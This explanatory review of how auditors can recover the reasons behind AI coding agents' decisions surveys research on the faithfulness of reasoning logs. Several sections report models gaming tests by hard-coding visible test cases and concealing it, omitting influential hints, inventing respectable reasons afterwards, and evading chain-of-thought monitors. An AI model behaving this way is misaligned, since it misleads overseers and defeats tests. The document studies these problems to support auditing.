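(C₁ and C₂ and ... and Cₙ) ⇒ C,

which means that if all the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. The agent continues until the remaining claims are specific enough to check directly. Software then tests whether each step is logically valid and verifies whichever of the final claims it can. Everything else goes to Alice as a checklist.

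| Claim | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| The formal version of the requirements captures what Alice wanted | Alice |
| Every output has a score, one of the three decisions and a list of reasons | Software |
| A higher score never leads to a milder decision | Software |
| The risk weights and thresholds follow good practice | Alice |
| The program can give only seven different reasons | Software |
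| None of those seven sentences speculates or accuses | Alice |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. Alice can read seven sentences, but not every explanation the program will ever produce.

Alice can also reject an assumption. In the sample code, a transaction involving a high-risk country adds 6 points, and mitigating circumstances can subtract up to 4. The program clears any account that scores below 4. An account whose only risk factor is such a transaction can therefore score 2 and be cleared without anyone looking at it. If Alice considers that unacceptable, she can reject the claim about weights and thresholds and trace which larger claims depended on it.

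The example also contains an error that Murphy and colleagues do not mention, and it shows why the first row matters. Alice asked for a whole-number score, but the agent's formal version allows any real number, and the code returns decimals. Software would confirm that the code meets the formal version, so only someone who compared that version with Alice's original request would notice the difference.

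If every item on the checklist holds, the steps together prove that the code is adequate. But the proof is only as reliable as Alice's answers. She could easily tick "The weights are appropriate" without much thought, and Murphy and colleagues note that a reviewer has an incentive to accept an explanation when rejecting it would mean more programming.

For an auditor, this kind of rationale avoids the problem of invented history because it explains only why the code is adequate, not how the agent arrived at it or which alternatives anyone considered. A stored checklist with Alice's dated answers would add the specific assumptions that a person accepted or refused, which most records lack. In the payment example, the item "It is acceptable to drop a payment after three failures" would have put the decision in front of the developer.

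Murphy and colleagues were still building the checking software, and they have not yet tested whether engineers find the checklists usable or catch more errors with them. They produced the sample program and rationale with a free version of GPT-5.2 and some manual revision.

### What developers want recorded

Developers now say they want this kind of information. For *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up 35 guidelines for using AI in software work from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers. A year later, they asked 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer to rate the guidelines that applied to their kind of work. The percentages below exclude "unsure" answers.

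| Guideline, abridged | Relevant to my work | Want to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to explore design alternatives, and demand that it keep the provenance of design decisions | 95% | 95% |
| Demand that everything AI produces from a reviewed design be traceable to its sources | 92% | 94% |
| Prohibit AI from finalising consequential design decisions or inferring unstated requirements | 92% | 84% |
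| Demand that AI support its claims with evidence and state its assumptions, reasoning and uncertainty | 99% | 99% |
| Demand that AI label its own contributions | 95% | 81% |

The developers' descriptions of their practice suggest what the provenance of a decision might contain, which the first guideline does not specify. They have AI generate several designs with their trade-offs, then choose one themselves. They also have it present its assumptions and the alternatives it rejected, and wait for confirmation before continuing. One participant at Pfizer described a system that links every claim the AI compiles to at least one source document.

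The developers agreed less about labelling AI's contributions. One feared that labels would weaken accountability by giving people an excuse to blame the AI. Another assumed that AI had generated most of the work and labelled the human parts instead. An auditor could work out who made a choice from labels on either the AI's parts or the human parts, as long as the whole team follows the same convention.

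These ratings show what developers would like, but getting people to want rationales was never the main difficulty. The 2008 review also found plenty of advocates for them. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have endorsed guidelines they would not follow in daily work, and that people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. The commits that Sun and colleagues examined are better evidence of what developers write down, and they rarely mentioned a rejected alternative.

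Asking the developer to confirm assumptions before the agent continues is more likely to last than most earlier schemes, because it helps the developer immediately by catching wrong assumptions before they become code. It also produces a dated answer from a person, which the agent can't supply afterwards. The drawback is that it interrupts the developer, and designers had the same complaint about the tools of the 1980s. One participant wanted the number of questions to depend on the risk. Under that rule, an agent could word a log message by itself but would have to ask before it dropped a customer's payment.

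## How the faithfulness of reasoning logs is measured

When an agent fills a gap without asking anyone, its reason may be recorded only in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. A reasoning log is a stored copy of that text. Suppose the log for the payment code contains "The provider allows three attempts, so stop after the third." An auditor can treat this as the reason for the three-attempt limit only if the sentence is faithful, meaning it reflects what determined the model's output.

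### Faithful, correct and readable

The sentence is easy to read and correct, because the provider does allow three attempts. But the model may have written three because another file in the project retries three times, and it might have written three even if the provider had allowed ten. The log would then contain a fact that had no effect on the code.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from validity. A chain of thought is valid if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on while producing its answer. A model that relies on a mistaken step and writes it down produces reasoning that is faithful but invalid. This can be more useful to an auditor than a sound argument the model never used, because the mistake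 explains the output.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, especially on the harder problems. The experiment included no incentive for concealment.

An auditor can judge from the log alone whether the reasoning is readable, and often whether it is valid. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to experiment on the model. They change the prompt or the reasoning and see how this affects the answer, or they examine the model's internal computations as it writes.

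### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading cues to hard reasoning tasks, for example by attributing one of the answers to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

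Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the hint.
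4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's role.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model first answers B to a chemistry question. The prompt then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, and the model switches to D. If its reasoning contains only chemistry, with no mention of the professor, the case counts as unfaithful even if the chemistry looks correct.

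Young ran the models 41,832 times and found 10,276 cases where a written hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. The rate was 56.3% for QwQ-32B and 81.0% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, though both have 32 billion parameters.

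The kind of hint mattered, and so did the method of judging:

| What the hint contained | Cases | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
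| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The method in the last column counts reasoning as faithful if it contains a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes. A panel of three other models judges the rest. In the other method, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. If a model mentions the professor but then presents D as its own conclusion, the keyword search counts the reasoning as faithful, but Sonnet may not. The expert hint therefore has the highest rate in the last column but the second-lowest in Sonnet's. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human judgments, so his results do not show which is more accurate.

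The wording of the hints can also shift the results. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the provider may have updated the model. One of his hints instructed the model to use the information. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model under one test, and an auditor cannot use it as the probability that a given log is faithful.

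Some of the apparent failures may also be accidents. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, and a model that switched at random to one of the three other options would pick the hinted one a third of the time. Its reasoning would not mention the hint because the hint had played no part in the choice.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), as summarized by Nwadike and colleagues, object more broadly that hint tests treat reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a cue that affected the answer. Incomplete reasoning can still help produce the answer, and the omitted cue may have had its effect through the written steps. This is a fair criticism of the claim that such reasoning plays no part in producing the answer. It is less useful to an auditor, who may need to know about the omitted cue.

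Coding sessions contain many potential cues, such as standing instructions, existing code and the model's own earlier replies. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked at more natural prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* and, Young reports, frequently found unfaithful reasoning too. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If coding agents behave similarly, they may be least likely to log the cues that led them to a good result.

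A model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A team that keeps only an agent's final answer could therefore lose most of these acknowledgments.

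### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

A log can include every important cue and still have had no effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this by editing the reasoning of Claude models and checking whether the answers changed.

| Edit | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the reasoning |
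|---|---|---|
| Cut | Removes the later steps and makes the model answer at once | The answer stays the same, so the model did not need those steps |
| Corrupt | Puts a mistake into one step | The answer stays the same, so the model may not have relied on that step |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the steps without changing their meaning | The answer changes, so it depended on something other than the stated meaning |

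In the payment code example, the second edit would change "The provider allows three attempts" to "The provider allows five attempts". The model would then write the code from that point. If the new code makes five attempts, the sentence can influence the number. If it still makes three, the number probably came from somewhere else.

Lanham and colleagues found that the same model can depend heavily on its written reasoning for some tasks and barely use it for others. A good result on mathematics therefore does not establish that a model's reasoning about software design is faithful.

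If the answer doesn't change after a step is corrupted, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and worked around it. Researchers can edit only what the model wrote, so these tests cannot detect a cue that the reasoning never mentions. Hint tests are better for finding such omissions, though editing is better for finding steps that have no effect on the answer.

### Finding when the model settled on its answer

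Editing the reasoning text shows whether it affects the final answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which the model settles on that answer. They divide the reasoning into steps and, after each one, use a technique called the logit lens to convert the network's internal values into probabilities for possible next words. If the correct answer has a probability above 30%, they count the model as committed to it.

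They also check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. The alignment score is the share of steps at which the two checks agree. For example, if a model commits at step 2 of a six-step chain but does not write the answer until step 6, the checks agree only at steps 1 and 6, so the score is 33%.

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning and science. Alignment averaged 61.9% but ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model and problem set. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept producing text that looked like deliberation after its internal answer had stabilized. Language models that judged only the text had trouble identifying these passages because they looked like ordinary reasoning.

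Two further tests suggest that much of the later text did not affect the result. Replacing it with text from elsewhere lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these late steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. The researchers also removed the component of the model's internal values associated with the answer. In one case, this changed whether the model was right on 55% of the problems, which indicates that the signal they were reading influenced the output.

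Despite these results, some of the later text may have been useful checking. When people check a sum and find it correct, their answer doesn't change, and deleting the check afterwards would make no difference. Li and colleagues consider this explanation less likely, but their tests cannot rule it out for every passage. Their probe also tracks only the correct answer, so it does not show when a model settled on a wrong one, which an auditor investigating a failure would often want to know.

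### A program that memorizes its tests

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give an example closer to a code audit. They used reinforcement learning to train small models to repair faulty programs. The model made several attempts, a program scored them, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depended on passing tests that the model could see.

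In one example, the faulty program is supposed to check whether a small pattern appears inside a larger grid. It misreads the pattern and searches the wrong range of positions. The prompt includes eight tests with their expected results and a warning not to hard-code the test inputs as a lookup table.

Four models, each trained by a different method, still wrote programs that compare the input with the eight known grids and return the stored "Yes" or "No" for the matching grid. These programs pass all eight visible tests without searching for a pattern, but they fail hidden tests that use other grids.

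The reasoning differs more than the programs do. The reasoning of the model with ordinary training describes cases that the old code supposedly fails to handle, such as an empty list, and never mentions the test inputs. An auditor who read this log would expect a normal repair. The reasoning of the other three models contains the lookup table, so the auditor could see the shortcut before opening the finished program.

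Even in those three logs, the table is called a "corrected version" of the code and is not described as a way around the tests. For their main count of disclosures, Jia and colleagues searched the reasoning for lookup code. They also had a language model judge whether the reasoning revealed the strategy, with similar results. An auditor would still have to recognize what the code does and compare it with the warning in the prompt.

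Ordinary unfaithful reasoning is easier to catch in this example than in most audits, because the finished program contains the table and anyone who reads it can find the shortcut. The payment code doesn't show where the number three came from.

### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues treat the problem as one of information flow. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes from P through C to A. In the lookup-table case, the model can take the test inputs directly from P to A, while C contains something else.

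They set three requirements for faithful reasoning:

| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Someone who has read the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer |
| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer |
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | Changing the reasoning changes the answer |

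H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning that omits a planted hint violates completeness, because the prompt still contains something that helps predict the answer. If a model could discard its reasoning without changing its answer, the reasoning violates necessity. A reader cannot establish necessity from a transcript, because doing so requires changing the reasoning and observing the effect.

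Their most consistent training method, CoT Gradient, changes which parts of an attempt the model learns from. The model still produces its reasoning and answer in the usual way and receives the usual score. When the training adjusts the network's weights, however, only the positions in the text that belong to the reasoning contribute directly to the adjustment. For one layer of the network, the calculation is

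Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b.

X is the layer's input, Y is its output, W is its weights and b is a constant. The mask m is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ applies it position by position. The function sg leaves the value of W unchanged but stops training from adjusting W through that term. The two terms therefore add up to the ordinary output, XW + b, but the model can improve its score only by learning to write reasoning that leads to a high-scoring answer. Training does not directly adjust the model for copying something from the prompt into the answer.

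On the code repair task, the model with ordinary training often used a lookup table but almost never disclosed it. With CoT Gradient, the judging model found disclosure in nearly all cases where a lookup table was used. The pattern was the same for the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. CoT Gradient did not stop the cheating. Under every training method, the programs eventually passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

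A second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to shortcuts that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Models trained with CoT Gradient and models trained in the ordinary way were about equally accurate without hints, and followed the wrong hints about equally often. When a model followed a hint, its reasoning disclosed the hint less and less often as ordinary training went on. With CoT Gradient, the hint's influence was visible in about 90% of such cases, counting implicit mentions.

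Mentioning the hint more often would be of little value if the model had only learned to add the right words. To test this, the researchers ran an arithmetic experiment in which they changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changes to the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient, changes to the reasoning had as much effect or more, so the model had come to use its written steps to reach its answer.

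The evidence is limited to small models, short tasks and obvious shortcuts. The internal measures can also mislead. When Jia and colleagues compared two models whose faithfulness they had already judged from the models' reasoning, the less faithful one scored higher on one of their measures of necessity. They present the measures as indicators, not proof, of what a model computed.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using another model to look for bad behaviour in the reasoning. This avoids a known danger. In 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues, cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models penalized for bad reasoning kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked harmless. Bakker and Anwar tested their method on three models whose reasoning other training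 had made less informative, and all three improved. The method also helped models whose reasoning had not been degraded in this way.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

Many of the discouraging results come from tasks in which a model can take a shortcut in a single step. To follow a hint that the answer is D, for example, it only has to output D. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing from a monitor when a task cannot be done without written reasoning. A monitor is a person or program that reads the reasoning to detect bad behaviour.

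One reason to expect this is that, as Nwadike and colleagues explain, a language model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps each time it produces a piece of text. To carry out a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back, so a reader may be able to follow part of the calculation.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* supports the more optimistic view. It found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. Reading the reasoning was much more effective than examining only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. This is good evidence for keeping reasoning logs, but a monitor needs only enough information to detect a particular kind of behaviour, so a log can reveal that an agent is cheating on its tests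 and still omit why it chose one legitimate design over another.

The results of Li and colleagues complicate the argument. They compared 35 combinations of model and problem set, and found that the timing of the reasoning tended to match the model's internal state less well where reasoning improved accuracy more (r = −0.42). The relationship depended heavily on one set of planning problems, and it was not statistically significant when they compared rankings instead of values. It also doesn't directly contradict Emmons and colleagues, because a model may need to write out part of a calculation and still reach the answer before stating it.

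Intent is harder to audit when the disputed choice is small, as it often is. An agent may need pages of reasoning to find out why failed payments are blocking a queue, and those pages probably contain much of the reasoning it actually used. But it can decide to drop a payment after the third failure in a single step, so it may write nothing about that choice, or give a reason that had no influence on it, even if the rest of the log is faithful.

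### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

Newer models need to write out less of their reasoning. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems when they cannot write out their reasoning. This ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and some changes to a model's architecture improve it further. Better text prediction is a central aim of the first stage of training, so they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

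The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, also reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, even when the problems were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

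This weakens the argument from necessity, because a newer model may be able to do a task without the written reasoning that last year's model needed. It also limits how long a faithfulness measurement stays useful. The models that Young, Li and Jia tested were mostly much smaller than today's leading systems, and none of the three studies measured a model like GPT-6 Astra. A team that relies on reasoning logs would need to repeat the tests whenever it changes models, preferably on tasks like its own. It would also need to record the exact model version with each log so that an auditor knows which results apply.

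## What a reasoning log can prove in an audit

An auditor usually has to judge one output, and a model's average faithfulness rate doesn't show whether the log for that output is faithful. The auditor can still work out how much the presence or absence of a sentence in the log should change their opinion.

### Why an admission counts for more than silence

Suppose the auditor suspects that an agent took a shortcut, such as writing code that passes only the tests it could see. The numbers here are invented. The agent took the shortcut in 100 of 1,000 similar outputs, and the shortcut appears in the log for 60 of those 100. For nine of the other 900 (1%), the log contains false signs of a shortcut.

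| | Shortcut taken | No shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log mentions a shortcut | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| Log does not mention one | 40 | 891 | 931 |

Before opening the log, the auditor should put the probability of a shortcut at 10%. If the log mentions one, the probability rises to about 87% (60 out of 69). If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 4% (40 out of 931).

The general formula is Bayes' rule. With S for "the agent took the shortcut" and M for "the log mentions it",

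P(S | M) = P(M | S) P(S) / [P(M | S) P(S) + P(M | not S) P(not S)].

A log that mentions the shortcut is strong evidence that the agent took it, because a mention is 60 times as likely when the agent took the shortcut as when it didn't. The absence of a mention is only weak evidence that the agent didn't take it, because 40% of logs from runs with the shortcut don't mention it, compared with 99% of logs from runs without it.

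If the model mentions only 25% of its shortcuts, a mention in the log still raises the probability that it took one to about 74%, but the lack of a mention lowers it only to about 8%, barely below the starting point. For the lack of a mention to lower the probability to 1%, the model would have to mention 91% of its shortcuts. None of the models Young tested reached that rate, even though the test was much simpler than a coding session.

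The starting probability of a shortcut is also higher for disputed outputs, because something has already made people suspicious. If the auditor starts at 50% and 60% of the model's shortcuts appear in its logs, a log that shows no shortcut still leaves a probability of about 29% that the model took one.

An admission is evidence this strong only if false admissions are rare. A log might contain "I could store the expected results, but the instructions forbid it", which describes a shortcut the model considered and rejected. An auditor searching for keywords could count that sentence as an admission. If such sentences appeared in 10% of the logs without a shortcut, a match would raise the probability of a shortcut from 10% to only 40%. The auditor therefore has to read the passage and compare it with the code.

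### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in a single log

An auditor would know more if a program could tell whether a given log was faithful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested how well such detectors work on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of questions and answers with reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The questions cover logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions, and the reasoning comes from four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

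The labellers judged the reasoning unfaithful for 233 of the 514 wrong answers but only 107 of the 789 right ones, so wrong answers account for 69% of the reasoning judged unfaithful.

Angdembay and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful log as more suspicious than a random faithful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
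|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Automatic measures | At most 0.65 | At most 0.67 | None detectably above chance |
| A language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The automatic measures include checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and deleting one step at a time to see how much the answer's probability changes. None of them did better than assuming that the reasoning behind every wrong answer is unfaithful. That assumption is useless to an auditor who already knows the answer is wrong. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer. Among wrong answers, it still ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order.

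This is a serious limitation because people mostly commission audits when something has gone wrong. The auditor then needs to distinguish an honest mistake from reasoning that had little to do with the output, and the detectors were worst at making that distinction.

The deletion measure was misleading. For right answers, deleting a step changed the probability by an average of 0.23 when the labellers considered the reasoning faithful and 0.41 when they considered it unfaithful, the opposite of the pattern the measure relies on. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the missing step again, whereas reasoning written to fit a particular answer fails without it.

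These results come from one set of labels, on short questions and small or older models. The uncertainty is wide enough that the automatic measures might have a modest ability to detect unfaithful wrong answers. The labellers could probably see which answers were wrong, which may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues found the same split between right and wrong answers using a separate, simpler label.

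Access to the model's internal values might help. For Llama's wrong answers, a simple classifier that read those values scored about 0.67, and combining it with the judge gave a modest improvement. The same method found no signal for Qwen's wrong answers. It also requires the model's weights, which vendors of closed models do not give to customers.

### Which sentence made the difference

An auditor who accepts a model's log as broadly genuine will look for the sentence that determined its output. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text reveals which steps mattered.

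They measure a step's importance by restarting the model many times, once from just before the step and once from just after it. The importance is the difference in how often the model reaches its original answer:

A = P(same answer | restart after the step) − P(same answer | restart before it).

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake and should check, and the two sentences look equally important. The first check, of the problem setup, has no effect on the probability. The second time, the model checks the coordinates of a point and finds a wrong sign, which raises the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

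Du and colleagues repeated this for thousands of solutions that small Qwen models wrote to mathematics problems, restarting 50 times at each step. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. In the main comparison, only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Of the language models asked to find those steps, the best scored only a ninth as high as a perfect judge could have, given the noise in the measurements.

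Training a model to identify consequential steps helped, mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8–16% in right ones. Part of the advantage may come from an easy pattern, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer. This result does not conflict with that of Angdembay and colleagues, who studied whether the reasoning was faithful, not where the outcome changed.

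In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral disputes from an online forum. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt included a hint about the right verdict. The hint had largely settled the answer beforehand, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint usually didn't change the answer.

The judges in this study were language models, and people might do better or worse. A step can also score zero and still give the true reason. If the prompt for the payment code included the provider's limit, the model might write three attempts every time, with or without "The provider allows three attempts" in the log. The measurement is useful for finding where the outcome was still open, but it doesn't identify every reason.

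An auditor could repeat the measurement on a disputed log if they had the raw reasoning and if the model were still available and could continue from the middle of that reasoning. With 50 restarts for each of 300 steps, this would take 15,000 runs.

### Asking the model afterwards

Asking the model why it did something takes much less work. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, checked the answers in a setting where they knew the cause. They asked three open models for lists that nearly always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning instructing it to leave that item out.

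Some inserted sentences gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Others gave a hostile one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists without the item | Model gave the inserted reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 56.4% | 35.3% |
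| | Hostile | 73.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| | Hostile | 91.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 86.1% | 14.2% |
| | Hostile | 92.2% | 1.0% |

When the models did not give the inserted reason, they usually made up another, such as wanting to include a wider range of scientific fields. These explanations sounded more respectable than the real cause, so an auditor would have had little reason to doubt them.

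The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of lists with an inserted reason, including lists that still named the item. If they also asked about the lists that named the item, the question made no sense for those lists and the model had nothing to disclose. They also counted a disclosure only if the model both repeated the reason and presented it as its own. And a model may treat a sentence that someone else inserted differently from its own reasoning. But even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed reasons most often, seldom disclosed the hostile reason, and auditors are most interested in reasons that look bad.

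Asking the model months later adds another problem, because it may no longer receive its original reasoning. OpenAI leaves out earlier reasoning when a customer continues a conversation with a model from a different family. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 also drops it. A team that asks its current model about payment code written last January will therefore probably get a new guess. The auditor can investigate that guess but should not record it as the reason for the decision.

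### Raw, summarized and encrypted reasoning

Most of these experiments need the raw chain of thought, which customers of the largest American providers generally can't get. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw text either. Google's *Gemini thinking* (June 2026 version) describes a similar arrangement for Gemini 3.5 and earlier models, as does SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* for Grok 4.7. Meta's setup instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 also request a summary and encrypted reasoning. But the Chinese company DeepSeek returns the chain of thought as ordinary text that customers can store, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

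| Provider | What the customer can read | What the customer receives in encrypted form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary; on newer models, only if the customer asks for it | The full reasoning |
| OpenAI | A summary, if the customer asks for it; some models may require identity checks on the organisation | The reasoning, when OpenAI is not storing the reply |
| Google | A summary, if the customer asks for it | A representation of the model's reasoning state |
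| SpaceXSI | A summary | The reasoning, with every reply from its Responses interface |
| DeepSeek | The chain of thought | – |

A team that accepts the default settings may be storing no readable reasoning. On Anthropic's newer models, the log then contains a reasoning entry with an empty text field. The team has to change the setting before the session, because asking the model afterward to repeat its reasoning in the reply doesn't reliably work, and several of Anthropic's models may refuse.

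The encrypted copy lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning when the customer sends it back, but neither the customer nor an auditor can read it. For some of Anthropic's newest models, the encrypted reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so an outside auditor couldn't pass it to the same model from their own account. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning that comes from another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onward, it also discards the reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. OpenAI says it removes reasoning partly to guard against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. Keeping the encrypted copy costs little, and a provider might agree to decrypt it in a serious dispute, but a team shouldn't count on that.

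A summary may leave out a shortcut either because the model omitted it from its reasoning or because the summarizing model dropped it. To continue the invented example, suppose the reasoning mentions 60% of shortcuts and the summary preserves 70% of those mentions. A reader of summaries sees 42% of the shortcuts, and if a summary mentions none, the probability that the model took one falls from 10% to about 6%. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but a small choice, such as what happens after the third failed payment, may not count as a key idea.

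A summary can also mix reasoning with progress updates, which some Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a customer asks for summaries, both arrive in the same form, with no label to distinguish them. A sentence such as "The retry limit is in place, so the next step is the tests" may be a note to the user rather than part of the reasoning that led to the limit.

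A model may have reasoned even if its summary is blank. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that o3 and GPT-5 returned blank summaries when they had requested them. Replies that appear to come from OpenAI staff confirmed the problem, particularly for requests that include tools, which coding agents use constantly. They also described occasional blanks as expected, even with GPT-5.2. A team can avoid mistaking a blank summary for a lack of reasoning by storing the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI report with the reply. If the count is 4,000 and the summary is blank, the auditor knows the record is incomplete.

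An organisation that expects difficult audits could use a model that returns its raw reasoning, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. It could then store the full text and repeat the restart experiments years later with the same weights. Whether that justifies using a possibly weaker model depends on the work. For most code, a good specification and a record of who approved what would probably help an auditor more.

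### Sound and unsound uses of the log

A reasoning log is most useful for showing an auditor where to look. Suppose the log for the payment code contains "The tests stop after the third attempt, so dropping the payment will pass." The auditor can open the tests, confirm that none of them checks what happens to the money, and report the gap. The finding depends on the tests, so it holds whether or not the log was faithful.

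An admission in a reasoning log is strong evidence, even if the auditor can't confirm it elsewhere, when the passage describes what the model did and the auditor has the original text. If the auditor has only a summary, they should quote it as a summary, because another model chose the words.

The log can also help establish what people could have known. If it contains the warning "This will lose some customers' payments", and other records show the developer had that warning on screen before approving the code, the developer could have foreseen the loss, whether or not the warning influenced the model.

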